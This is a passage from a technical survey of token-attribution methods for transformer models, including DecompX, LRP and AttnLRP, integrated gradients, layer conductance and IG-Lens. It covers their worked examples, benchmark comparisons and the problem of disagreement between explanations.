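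### Carrying one vector per token

Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, do without scalar edge weights altogether. They split the hidden state at each position $i$ into one vector for every input token $k$:

$$x_i=\sum_k x_{i\leftarrow k}$$

At the input, the vector at position $i$ belongs entirely to token $i$ and the other parts are zero. DecompX then takes the parts through each layer of a BERT-like model alongside the real computation:

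1. In the attention block, position $i$ collects token $k$'s part from every position $j$ and transforms it as the real heads do. With $W^h$ for the combined value and output matrices of head $h$, the new part is $\sum_h\sum_j a^h_{ij}\,x_{j\leftarrow k}W^h$.
2. The skip connection adds the old part $x_{i\leftarrow k}$. No residual weight is necessary, because the vectors already have their actual sizes.
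3. The normalisation step subtracts each part's own mean and divides by the standard deviation of the whole hidden state. All parts have the same divisor, so they still add up correctly.
4. The MLP multiplies each part by its first matrix, applies an activation function and multiplies by its second matrix.
5. A second skip connection and normalisation finish the layer.

The model also adds constant vectors, called biases, at many of these steps. They don't come from any token, but without them the parts wouldn't add up to the hidden state. DecompX divides each bias $b$ among the tokens in proportion to $|b\cdot z_k|$, where $z_k$ is token $k$'s part at that step. In one of Modarressi and colleagues' examples, leaving out the biases kept the tokens in the same order but shifted their scores relative to zero, which changed which tokens counted for and against the prediction. It also gave the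 separator tokens too much weight. The sign of a token's score can therefore depend on how a method divides the biases.

The activation function $f$ is harder to decompose, because a non-linear function of a sum isn't the sum of the function's values on each part. For a neuron with input $x$, DecompX replaces $f$ with the line through the origin and $(x, f(x))$. It then multiplies each token's part of $x$ by the line's slope, $f(x)/x$.

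ReLU outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. If token a contributes 5 and token b contributes −3, the input is 2 and the slope is 1, so the contributions stay 5 and −3. If they contribute 2 and −3, the input is −1 and both the output and the slope are 0. Both contributions then become 0, even though the neuron would have output 2 without token b. The Shapley values would be 1 for a and −1 for b. These also add up to 0, so requiring the parts to add up to the output doesn't rule out either answer.

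BERT uses a smoother function called GELU, for which the choice of rule can change even the sign of the slope. At an input of −1, DecompX's line has a slope of 0.16, while the function's derivative is −0.08. Modarressi and colleagues assume that the activation function never decreases. They acknowledge that GELU decreases for some negative inputs but ignore this because its values there are small.

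After the last layer, DecompX passes the CLS position's parts through the classifier, treating its activation function in the same way. Every token then has a score for each class, and for any class the scores add up to the model's output:

$$y_c=\sum_k y_{c\leftarrow k}$$

The scores therefore depend on the class, unlike those of GlobEnc and ALTI, which stop at the last hidden state.

DecompX also predicts the effect of masking tokens better than those two methods, but its scores match human judgments no better. In the unconstrained sentiment classifiers of Ferreira and colleagues, its agreement with human-marked words was 58.5 when the decomposition included the classification head and 57.5 when it did not, close to ALTI's 59.0. Including the head made more difference after training had forced rollout to agree with the marked words, when DecompX's agreement rose to 81.3 without the head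 but only to 76.9 with it. Perhaps some of the content that this training moved towards the CLS position had little effect on the decision.

### What one number per edge loses

A vector decomposition is still a sum over paths. In a model with one head per layer and no MLPs or normalisation, token $k$'s part of the last hidden state is

$$x_{i\leftarrow k}=\sum_{\text{paths}} x_k\,M_1M_2\cdots M_L$$

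Here $M_\ell$ is the identity matrix if the path follows the skip connection in layer $\ell$, and the attention weight times $W_\ell$ if it goes through attention. Rollout replaces each of these matrices with a single number before multiplying, so it loses the direction of the vector carried along a path.

Suppose a position holds (3, 0) from token a and (−1, 1) from token b, so its hidden state is (2, 1). The next layer reads only the second coordinate. All of what it reads came from token b, but a rule that scores the position before looking at the next layer can't take this into account:

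| How the credit is computed | Token a | Token b |
|---|---|---|
| Shares of vector length | 68% | 32% |
| ALTI's closeness to the output | 100% | 0% |
| Exact sum, second coordinate | 0 | 1 |
| Exact sum, first coordinate | 3 | −1 |

Although ALTI is often the better edge score, it does worst here because token a's vector is closest to the full hidden state. A better edge score would not solve the problem in general. A second head might read only the first coordinate, where token a contributes 3 and token b contributes −1, and one pair of percentages can't be accurate for both heads.

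Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, express the same idea for any direction in a layer. They show that several attribution methods calculate a direction's relevance by multiplying the activation along it by the model's response along it. In the example, the activation along the first coordinate is 2 but the response is 0, so the relevance is 0. They use this to search image classifiers for the directions that matter most to a prediction, which may not be the ones where the activations vary most.

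Storing the vector parts takes far more memory than storing the hidden states. For a 512-token text in BERT-base, which has 768 numbers per hidden state, the parts after one layer contain about 200 million numbers, while the hidden states contain about 400,000. In the middle of the MLP, the vectors are four times as long.

### Passing the score backwards

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, avoids that cost by working from the output down. It starts with the score of one class or token and divides it among the numbers in the layer below, then divides each share again until it reaches the input. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) used an early version to rank the heads of a translation model and stopped at the layer with those heads. With $R_i^{(\ell)}$ for the relevance of number $i$ in layer $\ell$, the guiding principle is conservation:

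$$\sum_i R_i^{(0)}=\sum_i R_i^{(1)}=\cdots=\sum_i R_i^{(L)}=y_c$$

For a linear layer, let $z_{ij}$ be the amount that input $i$ adds to output $j$. The basic rule gives each input its share of that output's relevance:

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj}}\,R_j$$

For each output, the numerators add up to the denominator, so the total relevance of the inputs equals that of the outputs. In practice, a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero, and biases also receive some of the relevance. If the first coordinate from the example above has a relevance of 2, token a receives 3 and token b receives −1, as in the exact sum.

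Multiplying gradients by inputs does not conserve relevance through normalisation. Doubling a vector before normalisation leaves the result almost unchanged, so the gradient along the vector is close to zero and nearly all the relevance disappears. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) identifies attention heads and normalisation as the main causes of unreliable explanations. Its method, which later papers call CP-LRP, treats the attention weights and the standard deviations as constants, so both steps become linear and the basic rule applies.

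DecompX makes the same assumptions. For activation functions, LRP passes each output's relevance unchanged to its single input, which is equivalent to DecompX's line through zero. If both methods leave the biases out of the token scores, they agree on every token's score, because both multiply the token's embedding by the same chain of matrices and only do the multiplications in a different order. DecompX explains all classes in one forward run, while LRP needs one backward pass per class but uses far less memory. LRP also doesn't require special software. Arras and colleagues prove that one can compute LRP scores by freezing the right factors, running ordinary backpropagation and multiplying the gradients by the activations. On BERT-base, their implementation of the AttnLRP variant was nearly twice as fast as the existing toolbox.

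A mistake in these rules is easy to miss. In *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) applied existing rules to five image transformers whose layers merge patches or limit attention to small windows, and used plain gradients where no rule existed. Deep inside the networks, the total relevance fell to exactly zero or grew several times too large, but the heatmaps still pointed at the right object. Scores that add up to zero still have a maximum, so a test that checks only where the maximum is can't detect the error. Their software therefore stops if any normalisation step runs without its special rule.

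### Giving the attention weights a share

Attributions that treat attention weights as fixed omit how tokens influence where a head attends, as in the "Aunt Sally" example from Ameisen and colleagues. AttnLRP, by Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), also propagates relevance through the attention weights.

A head multiplies attention weights by values. When several numbers multiply together, AttnLRP gives each an equal share of the product's relevance. If an attention weight of 0.5 and a value of 4 produce an output of 2, each receives 1, whereas CP-LRP gives the whole 2 to the value. The weight's share then has to pass back through the softmax. If $x_i$ are the scores that enter the softmax, $s_i$ the attention weights that come out and $R_i$ the relevance of those weights, the rule is

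$$R_i^{\text{in}}=x_i\Bigl(R_i-s_i\sum_j R_j\Bigr)$$

The relevance of each score, which is a product of a query and a key, again splits equally between the two.

The softmax rule doesn't conserve relevance among the tokens. Suppose two scores of 2 and 0 produce weights of 0.88 and 0.12, and the first weight has a relevance of 1 and the second has none. The rule passes 0.24 to the first score and nothing to the second, so 0.76 of the relevance doesn't reach either score. Achtibat and colleagues assign this part to a hidden bias. They argue that some of a softmax's output can't be attributed to any input, because it outputs equal weights even when all its inputs are zero.

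That is reasonable, but the rule also depends on an arbitrary zero point. Adding 1 to both scores leaves the attention weights unchanged, yet the scores now receive 0.36 and −0.12.

Nishankar and colleagues measured how much relevance is lost in image transformers. Their version with AttnLRP's softmax rule kept 0.29 of the relevance, compared with 0.82 for fixed attention weights. They therefore prefer fixed weights and call the softmax version a heuristic that sharpens contrast. However, on ViT-B, a standard image transformer, the softmax version located the object better.

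Attributions that add up to the correct total are only weak evidence that the total is split correctly between tokens. Achtibat and colleagues mention that sharing the missing relevance equally among the inputs would restore strict conservation, but this would add no information about the model. Arras and colleagues excluded some earlier LRP variants because those variants only rescale the scores afterwards to make them add up. Sarpong and Commey list the conservation rule, along with the baseline, among five modelling choices that define an attribution.

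Arras and colleagues tested the alternatives on sentences where a model had to choose between a singular and a plural verb. They explained the difference between the scores of the two forms and counted how often one of the two highest-scored tokens belonged to the verb's subject:

| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | 86.7% | 88.5% | 69.0% | 61.4% |
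| LRP with fixed weights | 68.8% | 73.8% | 82.3% | 69.0% | 74.7% |
| AttnLRP | 77.5% | 70.5% | 77.9% | 88.4% | 88.5% |
| Random scores | 8.0% | 27.7% | 27.7% | 24.1% | 24.1% |

The best method differs between model families, and Arras and colleagues couldn't explain why. Achtibat and colleagues offer a partial reason, based on a test of how often the highest-scored token was part of the answer to a question. The rate for Mixtral 8x7b was 96% with AttnLRP and only 50% with CP-LRP, but for Flan-T5-XL the rates were 94% and 91%. They attribute the gap on Mixtral to its additional softmax functions and to its gated MLPs, which multiply two activations together. Llama also has gated MLPs, but BERT doesn't, and AttnLRP still beat fixed weights on BERT.

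*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite result for BERT-base. It compares each method's scores with the changes in the predicted class's score when tokens are masked one at a time. On short film reviews, the average correlation with these changes was 0.52 for CP-LRP and 0.22 for AttnLRP. On longer reviews, the correlations were nearly equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. Holding the attention weights constant in a single layer improved agreement with the masking results most in the middle and later layers.

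The two studies tested different things. One used the grammatical subject, which the model ought to rely on, and the other measured what happens when a word is masked. You et al. suspect the softmax rule for two reasons. First, a head can attend equally to every token by default, and the rule may still treat this as evidence. Second, the rule follows the softmax's slope at the current input, which can be a poor guide to what happens when a token is removed. Their results support holding attention weights fixed to predict the effect of removing a single token in BERT, but they don't show that attention weights carry no useful credit.

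### Positions, operations and grouping

A token's position also contributes to the output. In many models, the input at each position is the sum of a token embedding and a position embedding. *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) proves that ignoring the position's share breaks conservation. If the token contributes 1 and the position 3 to a coordinate with relevance 4, an explanation that reports only the token's share omits three quarters of the relevance.

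Newer models such as Llama instead rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on the position. These rotations affect only the attention weights, so a method that holds those weights fixed can't assign them any relevance. Bakish and colleagues extend AttnLRP to collect this relevance separately in every layer and add it to the token's score. But their final score counts only positive values, so the token scores no longer add up to the output, even though the rules inside the network were designed to preserve that sum.

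To avoid the work of writing rules for each new type of layer, two recent methods define rules for basic operations. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) defines one rule for each elementary operation on arrays of numbers, so any layer built from those operations needs no rule of its own. Nishankar and colleagues sort the operations into four types: linear maps, products of two activations, normalisation or gating, and rearrangement. If each step conserves relevance, so does any sequence of steps. A model that mixes tokens in another way, such as by a recurrence, would need a fifth rule.

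When a rule assigns relevance one operation at a time, the result depends on how the programmer grouped the operations. You et al. give the example of $x_1x_2x_3$ with the values 2, 3 and 4, whose product is 24. If the program multiplies the first two numbers first, splitting relevance equally at each multiplication gives them 6 each and the third 12. If it multiplies the last two first, the relevances are 12, 6 and 6. Treating the whole product as one operation would give 8 to each. The function is the same in all three cases, and setting any input to zero lowers the output by 24.

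The same effect appeared in two small networks for recognising handwritten digits. The networks had identical weights and used attention without a softmax. They differed only in the order in which they multiplied the query, key and value matrices, so they computed the same function. Even so, AttnLRP's scores for the two networks had a correlation of only 0.79. Integrated gradients, whose scores add up to the change in output from a baseline, gave the same scores for both networks. However, those scores had a correlation of −0.37 with the effect of removing pixels, so they were inaccurate even though they were the same for both networks.

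You et al. suggest treating larger blocks of attention as single units when passing relevance back. Regrouping the multiplications inside a block would then make no difference, but someone would still have to choose where each block begins and ends, and how to divide its relevance among its inputs.

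## Path-integrated rules

A gradient measures how fast an output changes when an input changes slightly. Like a rollout score, it is a sum over paths of products of edge weights, but the edges are different. For an output $y$ and an input $x_i$, Du and colleagues write it as

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}=\sum_{\text{paths }p}\ \prod_{(u\to v)\in p}\frac{\partial v}{\partial u}$$

Each path runs from $x_i$ to $y$ through the same graph used to trace the strongest paths, and the edge weights are local derivatives. Because derivatives can be negative, the contributions of different paths can cancel. The graph also includes the queries, keys and MLPs that rollout leaves out. The result depends on which class's score is used as $y$.

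Suppose a network computes $h_1=x_1^2$ and $h_2=x_2$ in its lower layer and $y=h_1h_2$ in its upper layer, and both inputs are 1. Squaring multiplies $x_1$ by itself, so two edges lead from $x_1$ to $h_1$, each with a derivative of 1. The edge from $h_1$ to $y$ also has a derivative of 1, so the two paths from $x_1$ add up to a gradient of 2. The single path from $x_2$ gives a gradient of 1.

Multiplying these gradients by the inputs gives scores of 2 and 1, which add up to 3 although the output is only 1. A gradient is accurate for small changes, but these scores are meant to account for the output's whole rise from 0 to 1. Such scores can also be too small. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of $1-\text{ReLU}(1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is 0, so the only input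 gets a score of 0.

### Averaging gradients from a baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues introduced integrated gradients to solve this problem. The method starts from a baseline $x'$, a reference input that is supposed to contain no information, such as a black image. It averages the gradient over all inputs on the straight line from the baseline to the real input $x$, then multiplies by the change in each input:

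$$\text{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

For the function that goes flat, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the change in input, 2, gives a score of 1.

For any baseline, the scores add up to the change in output, $F(x)-F(x')$. This property is called completeness, and it corresponds to conservation in relevance propagation. In the tiny network with a baseline of (0, 0), both inputs equal $\alpha$ at a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the line. The gradients there are $2\alpha^2$ and $\alpha^2$. Their averages along the line are 2/3 and 1/3.

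The "path" in "path-integrated" is this line of inputs, not a route through the layers. At each point on the line, the gradient is a sum over every route through the network, with edge weights computed for that point. Integrated gradients averages these sums. In practice, 20 to 300 evenly spaced points usually bring the total attribution within 5% of the correct value, although Sundararajan and colleagues used up to 1,000 for a translation model.

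The path need not be straight. If $x_1$ moves from 0 to 1 before $x_2$ moves at all, the output stays at 0 until $x_2$ starts to change, so $x_2$ gets all the credit. Moving $x_2$ first gives all the credit to $x_1$, and both attributions are complete.

Sundararajan and colleagues justify the straight line by symmetry, because it is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two inputs that play the same role in the function and have equal values and baselines. Averaging over several paths can also meet this condition. Shapley values do so by averaging over one path for each order in which the inputs can be changed. If a function returns the smaller of two inputs, and the inputs are 1 and 3, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the 1, while Shapley values divide it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer over the other seems somewhat subjective.

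Later work found several other sets of conditions that single out the straight line. Sarpong and Commey consider these results support for integrated gradients, but point out that each one fixes the class of attribution methods and the path in advance. In a deep network, such results also don't determine which layer the line should be straight in, because a straight line of inputs usually becomes a curve of hidden states.

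### Layer by layer is not end to end

It might seem natural to apply integrated gradients to each layer separately and combine the results. In the tiny network, the upper layer multiplies $h_1$ and $h_2$, so a straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) in hidden space gives each of them 1/2. In the lower layer, $h_1$ depends only on $x_1$ and $h_2$ only on $x_2$, so each input inherits 1/2:

| Where the line is straight | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Total |
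|---|---|---|---|
| In the inputs, end to end | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| In each layer separately | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

Both answers are complete, so completeness can't choose between them.

End-to-end and layer-by-layer integration give different results because an average of products isn't the same as a product of averages. Along the input line, the upper layer's derivative with respect to $h_1$ is $\alpha$ and the lower layer's derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $2\alpha$. End-to-end integration averages their product, $2\alpha^2$, and gets 2/3. Layer-by-layer integration averages them separately, gets 1/2 and 1, and multiplies those to get 1/2.

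The end-to-end answer returns if the upper layer's integral follows the states that the network actually produces. When the inputs are $(\alpha,\alpha)$, the hidden state is $(\alpha^2,\alpha)$, which traces a curve instead of a straight line. Integrating along it gives

$$\int h_2\,dh_1=\int_0^1\alpha\cdot 2\alpha\,d\alpha=\tfrac23,\qquad \int h_1\,dh_2=\int_0^1\alpha^2\,d\alpha=\tfrac13$$

With matching baselines, the two procedures agree if either layer is linear, because a linear lower layer keeps a straight path straight and a linear upper layer has constant derivatives. Changing the scale of the inputs therefore doesn't change the attributions. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) gives the example of a model converted from Fahrenheit to Celsius, which produces the same attributions for the same temperatures. But transformer layers contain softmax functions, normalisation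 steps and products of activations, which are nonlinear, so the two procedures may disagree.

The equal split has some support, since setting either input to 0 reduces the output to 0 and the Shapley values are also 1/2 each. But the layer-by-layer answer depends on where one layer ends and the next begins. If the lower layer passed $x_1$ on unchanged and the upper layer squared it, the network would compute the same function, but the split would become 2/3 and 1/3. End-to-end integrated gradients doesn't have this problem because it depends only on the function.

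Sundararajan and colleagues trace similar failures in other methods to discrete gradients, which divide the total change in output by the total change in input. They argue that the chain rule doesn't hold for these ratios, but their formula has a single chain of quantities, so the intermediate changes cancel and the rule does hold. The rule fails when several inputs interact, as $h_1$ and $h_2$ do here.

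Chormai and colleagues make the same distinction for explanations that go through an intermediate layer. If each step preserves its total, the final scores add up to the output. But the individual input scores match those from a direct explanation only under further assumptions about the model and the method.

The hidden baseline also affects the attributions. If the lower layer adds a constant, so that $h_1=x_1^2+1$, the output for the input (1, 1) is 2, and the zero input produces the hidden state (1, 0) instead of (0, 0).

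| Procedure | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| End to end | 0.67 | 1.33 | 2 |
| Layer by layer, starting from the hidden state (1, 0) | 0.50 | 1.50 | 2 |
| Layer by layer, starting from zero in each layer | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.5 |

With a zero baseline in each layer, half a unit of credit goes to the constant rather than to any input. The combining rule therefore includes the choice of hidden line and hidden baseline, even when every layer uses integrated gradients.

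### Following the curve through a hidden layer

Layer conductance keeps the end-to-end answer and shows how it passes through a layer. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, use the chain rule to split an input's integrated gradient among the hidden units $h_j$ of one layer:

$$\text{Cond}_{ij}=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

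Both derivatives are inside the same integral, so the method averages their product along the path. Summing the results over the hidden units gives the integrated gradient of input $i$. Summing over the inputs instead gives a unit's total conductance, and the total conductances in any one layer add up to the whole change in output. In the tiny network, the total conductances are 2/3 for $h_1$ and 1/3 for $h_2$.

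Conductance therefore shows which hidden units carried each input token's credit, but doesn't give a new ranking of the tokens. In a transformer, summing the conductances of all units at one position would show how much of a token's credit passed through that position.

*Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje, 2018) proved that a unit's total conductance equals the integral of the upper layers' gradient with respect to that unit, taken along the curve that the input line traces in hidden space. The calculation on the tiny network is a special case of this result. The result also makes conductance easier to compute, because one can record the unit's value at points along the line, multiply each change in value by the gradient there, and add the products.

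Scores that follow the correct curve don't necessarily predict well what happens when one switches off a few units. Dhamdhere and colleagues tested this in an image classifier with 100 images, switching off the ten groups of units with the highest conductance in each image, one group at a time. The drop in the class score had a correlation of 0.79 with conductance and 0.92 with gradient times activation. They note that this test favours the gradient, because removing one group is much like taking a derivative.

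In a classifier of handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues reset the 10% of units that differed most from their baseline values and compared the change in output with the sum of those units' scores. In the second layer, the average error was 255.5 for conductance and 255.3 for a single gradient multiplied by the change in activation. DeepLIFT, which propagates differences from a reference input backwards through the network, had an error of 145.7. Completeness guarantees that the scores sum to the change in output only when all the units change together.

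On language models, interpolating at the input and interpolating in each layer can give noticeably different results. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compared the two as ways to score the connections between attention heads and MLPs. They kept different fractions of the highest-scored connections, replaced the activations carried by the others with those from an altered prompt, and measured how far the reduced model's behaviour was from the original's. Lower distances are better:

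| Task and model | Interpolating the input | Interpolating each layer | Single gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a sentence with the right name, Qwen 2.5 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| Questions about an object's colour, Llama 3.1 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Easier school science questions, Llama 3.1 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Harder school science questions, Llama 3.1 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.18 |

The two forms of interpolation nearly tie on most of the benchmark, but interpolating the input does much better on the science questions. It also needs only one set of runs instead of one per layer. However, in a model trained to contain a known circuit, interpolating each layer identified the circuit's connections better (0.81 against 0.71, where 1 is perfect). The single gradient's good results with Llama suggest that more careful integration isn't always worth the extra computation. These experiments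 score connections inside the model, so they don't show which method would rank input tokens better.

### Scaling an attention matrix

Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, integrate over attention weights instead of inputs. They multiply all of a layer's attention matrices by a number $\alpha$ that rises from 0 to 1. For head $h$ with attention matrix $A_h$, each connection's score is

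$$\text{Attr}_h(A)=A_h\odot\int_0^1\frac{\partial F(\alpha A)}{\partial A_h}\,d\alpha$$

At $\alpha=0$, no position in that layer attends to any position, including itself, but the skip connections still carry the old hidden states forward. Hao and colleagues use 20 steps and report an attribution time of about a second for a 128-token text in BERT-base, so each layer takes about a second or less. Chefer and colleagues' product of attention and gradient is close to a one-step version, except that it drops negative values.

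The scores in one layer add up to the change in output from turning on that layer's attention. Each layer's total therefore measures the effect of a different change, and the totals can't simply be added. Suppose that a word affects the prediction only if attention moves it in layer 1 and again in layer 2, and that this raises the output from 0 to 1. Switching off either layer returns the output to 0, so each layer gets a total of 1, and adding the totals would give 2 even though the output rose by only 1.

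Hao and colleagues combine the layers by building a tree. They add up the scores over the heads in each layer and keep only connections above 40% of the layer's largest score. They then choose the position with the highest total score over all layers as the top node and work downwards, adding connections to tokens that aren't yet in the tree. Finally, they connect the tree to the CLS token. This greedy procedure approximates a trade-off between a high total score and a small number of edges. The resulting tree shows how words group together but doesn't give one score per token.

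The connections it highlights affect the model's predictions. When Hao and colleagues used the scores to choose which attention heads to keep, BERT retained about 60% accuracy on MNLI with only 10% of its heads, compared with about 40% when they used a gradient-based method instead. They also used high-scoring word patterns to attack the model. For pairs whose second sentence follows from the first, adding one such pattern to the first sentence reduced accuracy from 82.87% to 0.8%.

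*Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE* objects that integrated gradients can't apply to attention maps alone, because the attention weights and the values both come from the same hidden states. But the integral is well defined if the values are held fixed, as in Hao and colleagues' method. A stronger objection is that the integration path passes through attention matrices that softmax can't produce. For example, halving an attention matrix makes each row sum to 0.5, but softmax rows always sum to 1.

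The same paper proposes computing integrated gradients for the hidden states at every layer's input and adding up each image patch's scores:

$$\text{CAH}_i=\sum_{\ell=0}^{L}\text{IG}_i^{(\ell)}$$

Summing scores over layers is meant to credit patches for information that has already moved to the CLS token, because a score computed at a later layer assigns that credit to CLS. But the sum also favors patches whose information moves late. If one patch's information moves to CLS in the first layer and an equally important patch's information moves in the twelfth, the second patch gets about twelve times as much credit. Integrated gradients at the input avoids the original problem because the CLS token doesn't yet contain anything from the image.

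### Combining attention and the MLP inside one layer

Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026), in *LIG*, tested layer-by-layer composition on BERT-base, though only within each layer. Their method, Layer-wise Integrated Gradients, treats the layer as two steps. It first measures how much each input token moves each attention head's output away from a baseline, then how much each head moves the layer's final output at the same position. For input token $i$ and output position $j$, it multiplies the normalised contributions and adds up over the heads:

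$$\hat c_{ij}=\sum_h \tilde c^{\,\text{attention}}_{ijh}\;\tilde c^{\,\text{MLP}}_{hj}$$

This resembles rollout's sum over middle positions, with heads in place of positions. The second step includes the output projection, the MLP and both normalisations. The contributions to each output position add up to 1, but some can be negative.

Suzuki and colleagues compared the result with integrated gradients applied to the whole layer at once, measuring the Euclidean distance between the two lists of shares on 1,700 sentences. When the whole-layer calculation started from the target token, with every position initially holding the hidden state of the position under study, the best combination had an average distance of 0.214. When it started from zero, the best distance was 0.769. For comparison, moving 15% of the credit from one token to another gives a distance of 0.21, and moving 54% gives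 0.76.

Suzuki and colleagues warn against comparing distances across these baselines, because the baseline changes both the shares and their scale. The 0.214 therefore doesn't show that the target-token baseline gives a better explanation. One likely reason for the gap is the skip connection, which carries the old hidden state forward. The two-step calculation holds that state fixed during the second step, so its direct contribution gets no credit. Whole-layer integration from zero includes that contribution. With the target-token baseline, the state at the position under study never changes, so both calculations give that state zero credit.

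Within each group, the attention baseline mattered more than the MLP baseline. Switching the start of the MLP step between zero and the attention output at the target-token baseline changed the distance by at most about 0.001. With zero baselines throughout, the distance was 0.777, so using the same kind of baseline everywhere didn't make the two calculations agree.

### Crediting layers instead of tokens

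*IG-Lens* (Nguyen, 2026) instead examines at which layer the probability of a predicted token appears. It applies the model's final normalisation and output layer to each hidden state at a single position. The result, $f(h_\ell)$, is the probability that the model would give the token if its computation stopped at layer $\ell$. Researchers call this kind of early readout the logit lens.

IG-Lens then draws a line from a baseline state to the first chosen layer's state, from there to the next chosen layer's state, and so on to the top. It credits each segment to the layer where it ends. The integral of a gradient between two points is the difference between the function's values there, so the sum telescopes:

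$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\bigl[f(h_{\ell_j})-f(h_{\ell_{j-1}})\bigr]=f(h_{\text{final}})-f(h_{\text{baseline}})$$

Each credit is the difference between two successive logit-lens probabilities, so computing it requires no gradients and the shape of the lines doesn't matter. When the credits are added up, the intermediate probabilities cancel, leaving only the last minus the first.

Nguyen applied the method to Llama-3.2-1B with the sentence "The capital of Vietnam is Hanoi". The token "capital" got 0.96 of its probability by layer 12, the lowest layer shown, then lost 0.08 at layer 14 before regaining it. For "anoi", the second part of "Hanoi", 0.59 came from the last layer. These numbers depend on which layers one includes. The 0.96 covers everything from the baseline to layer 12, and adding layer 6 would split it into two parts.

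The scores describe layers at one position, so they can't rank input tokens. They also don't account for what later attention blocks and MLPs do with a hidden state. If a layer wrote information that was essential for the final answer but unreadable until a later layer transformed it, IG-Lens would credit the later layer. Nguyen acknowledges this limitation and proposes testing whether the method identifies the layers whose removal lowers the probability most, but reports no results from such a test.

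Nguyen contrasts the method with layer conductance, whose scores don't add up to the change in prediction when summed across layers. This is only because the conductances within each layer already add up to the entire change, as Dhamdhere and colleagues showed.

### What the interpolated states and the baseline mean

Integration assumes that the model behaves meaningfully at the points between the baseline and the real input. A photograph at half brightness is still a photograph, but half of the embedding of "good" usually doesn't correspond to any word. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) notes that two texts can be blended as embeddings but not as strings. The gradients at these intermediate points therefore describe how the model responds to vectors that may never have appeared in training.

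Normalisation can make those gradients especially uninformative. If a model first normalises its input vectors, shrinking a vector to half or a hundredth of its length leaves the normalised version almost unchanged, so the output barely changes until the vector is nearly zero. Almost all of the change happens close to the baseline, where 20 evenly spaced points could miss it. Checking whether the scores add up would reveal this error, but it wouldn't show whether a zero vector was a sensible baseline.

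The baseline is supposed to represent absence. For images, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest black, but they acknowledge that random noise also contains no object. For text, they use zero vectors, which don't correspond to any valid input. They justify this choice by saying that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a zero vector is the extreme case of an unimportant word. They also recommend a baseline with a score near zero, but that isn't enough. One can slightly alter a picture of a microscope so that its score for "elephant" is zero, but with that picture as the baseline, the attribution would partly reflect the microscope.

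An input that equals its baseline always scores zero because its change is zero. With a black baseline, the black parts of an object get no credit even if the classifier relies on them. Using another sentence as the baseline avoids zero vectors at the ends of the line, but the scores then explain the difference between the model's outputs for the two sentences. Mueller and colleagues use prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the answer is "Mary", and replace the second "John" with a third name. If one applied integrated gradients to the input embeddings with the altered prompt as the baseline, only the replaced name could get a nonzero score. "Mary" would get zero, although the model needs it to get the answer.

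## How often the rules disagree on the same model

Two attributions of the same prediction can rank different tokens first, share few of their highest-scored tokens, order the whole input differently, or give one token opposite signs. Krishna, Han and colleagues asked 25 data scientists what they would call a disagreement between two explanations (*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, 2022). Of the 25, 21 mentioned different top features, 19 opposite signs, 18 a different order among the top features, and 16 a different relative order of particular features, such as salary and credit score in a loan decision.

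All but one said the scores themselves weren't comparable across methods. Scores from different combining rules aren't comparable either, because rollout scores add up to 1, flow scores have no fixed total, and integrated gradients add up to a change in output.

Most of the data scientists had often run into such conflicts at work. In 86% of the responses to a separate survey, people either chose between explanations arbitrarily, for example by trusting a favourite method, or didn't know how to choose.

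### Why the measures can give different answers

The simplest measure of overlap is the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations have in common. Krishna and colleagues call it feature agreement:

$$\frac{|\text{top}_k(E_a)\cap \text{top}_k(E_b)|}{k}$$

The top features are those with the largest attributions, ignoring sign. Stricter versions count a shared feature only if it also has the same rank, the same sign or both.

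Kendall's $\tau$ compares two complete rankings by looking at every pair of tokens:

$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs in the same order}-\text{pairs in opposite orders}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Kendall's $\tau$ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and 0 on average for unrelated rankings. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) also uses the share of all pairs that both methods put in the same order, which equals $(1+\tau)/2$ if there are no ties.

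Suppose method A gives two of ten tokens scores of 0.50 and 0.30. The other eight get scores from 0.0215 to 0.0285, in steps of 0.001. The table compares these scores with those from three versions of method B. Pearson correlation uses the scores themselves instead of their ranks.

| How B differs from A | Same top token? | Overlap of top two | Kendall's $\tau$ | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
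| The eight small scores are in reverse order | Yes | 100% | −0.24 | 1.00 |
| The top two scores are swapped | No | 100% | 0.96 | 0.84 |
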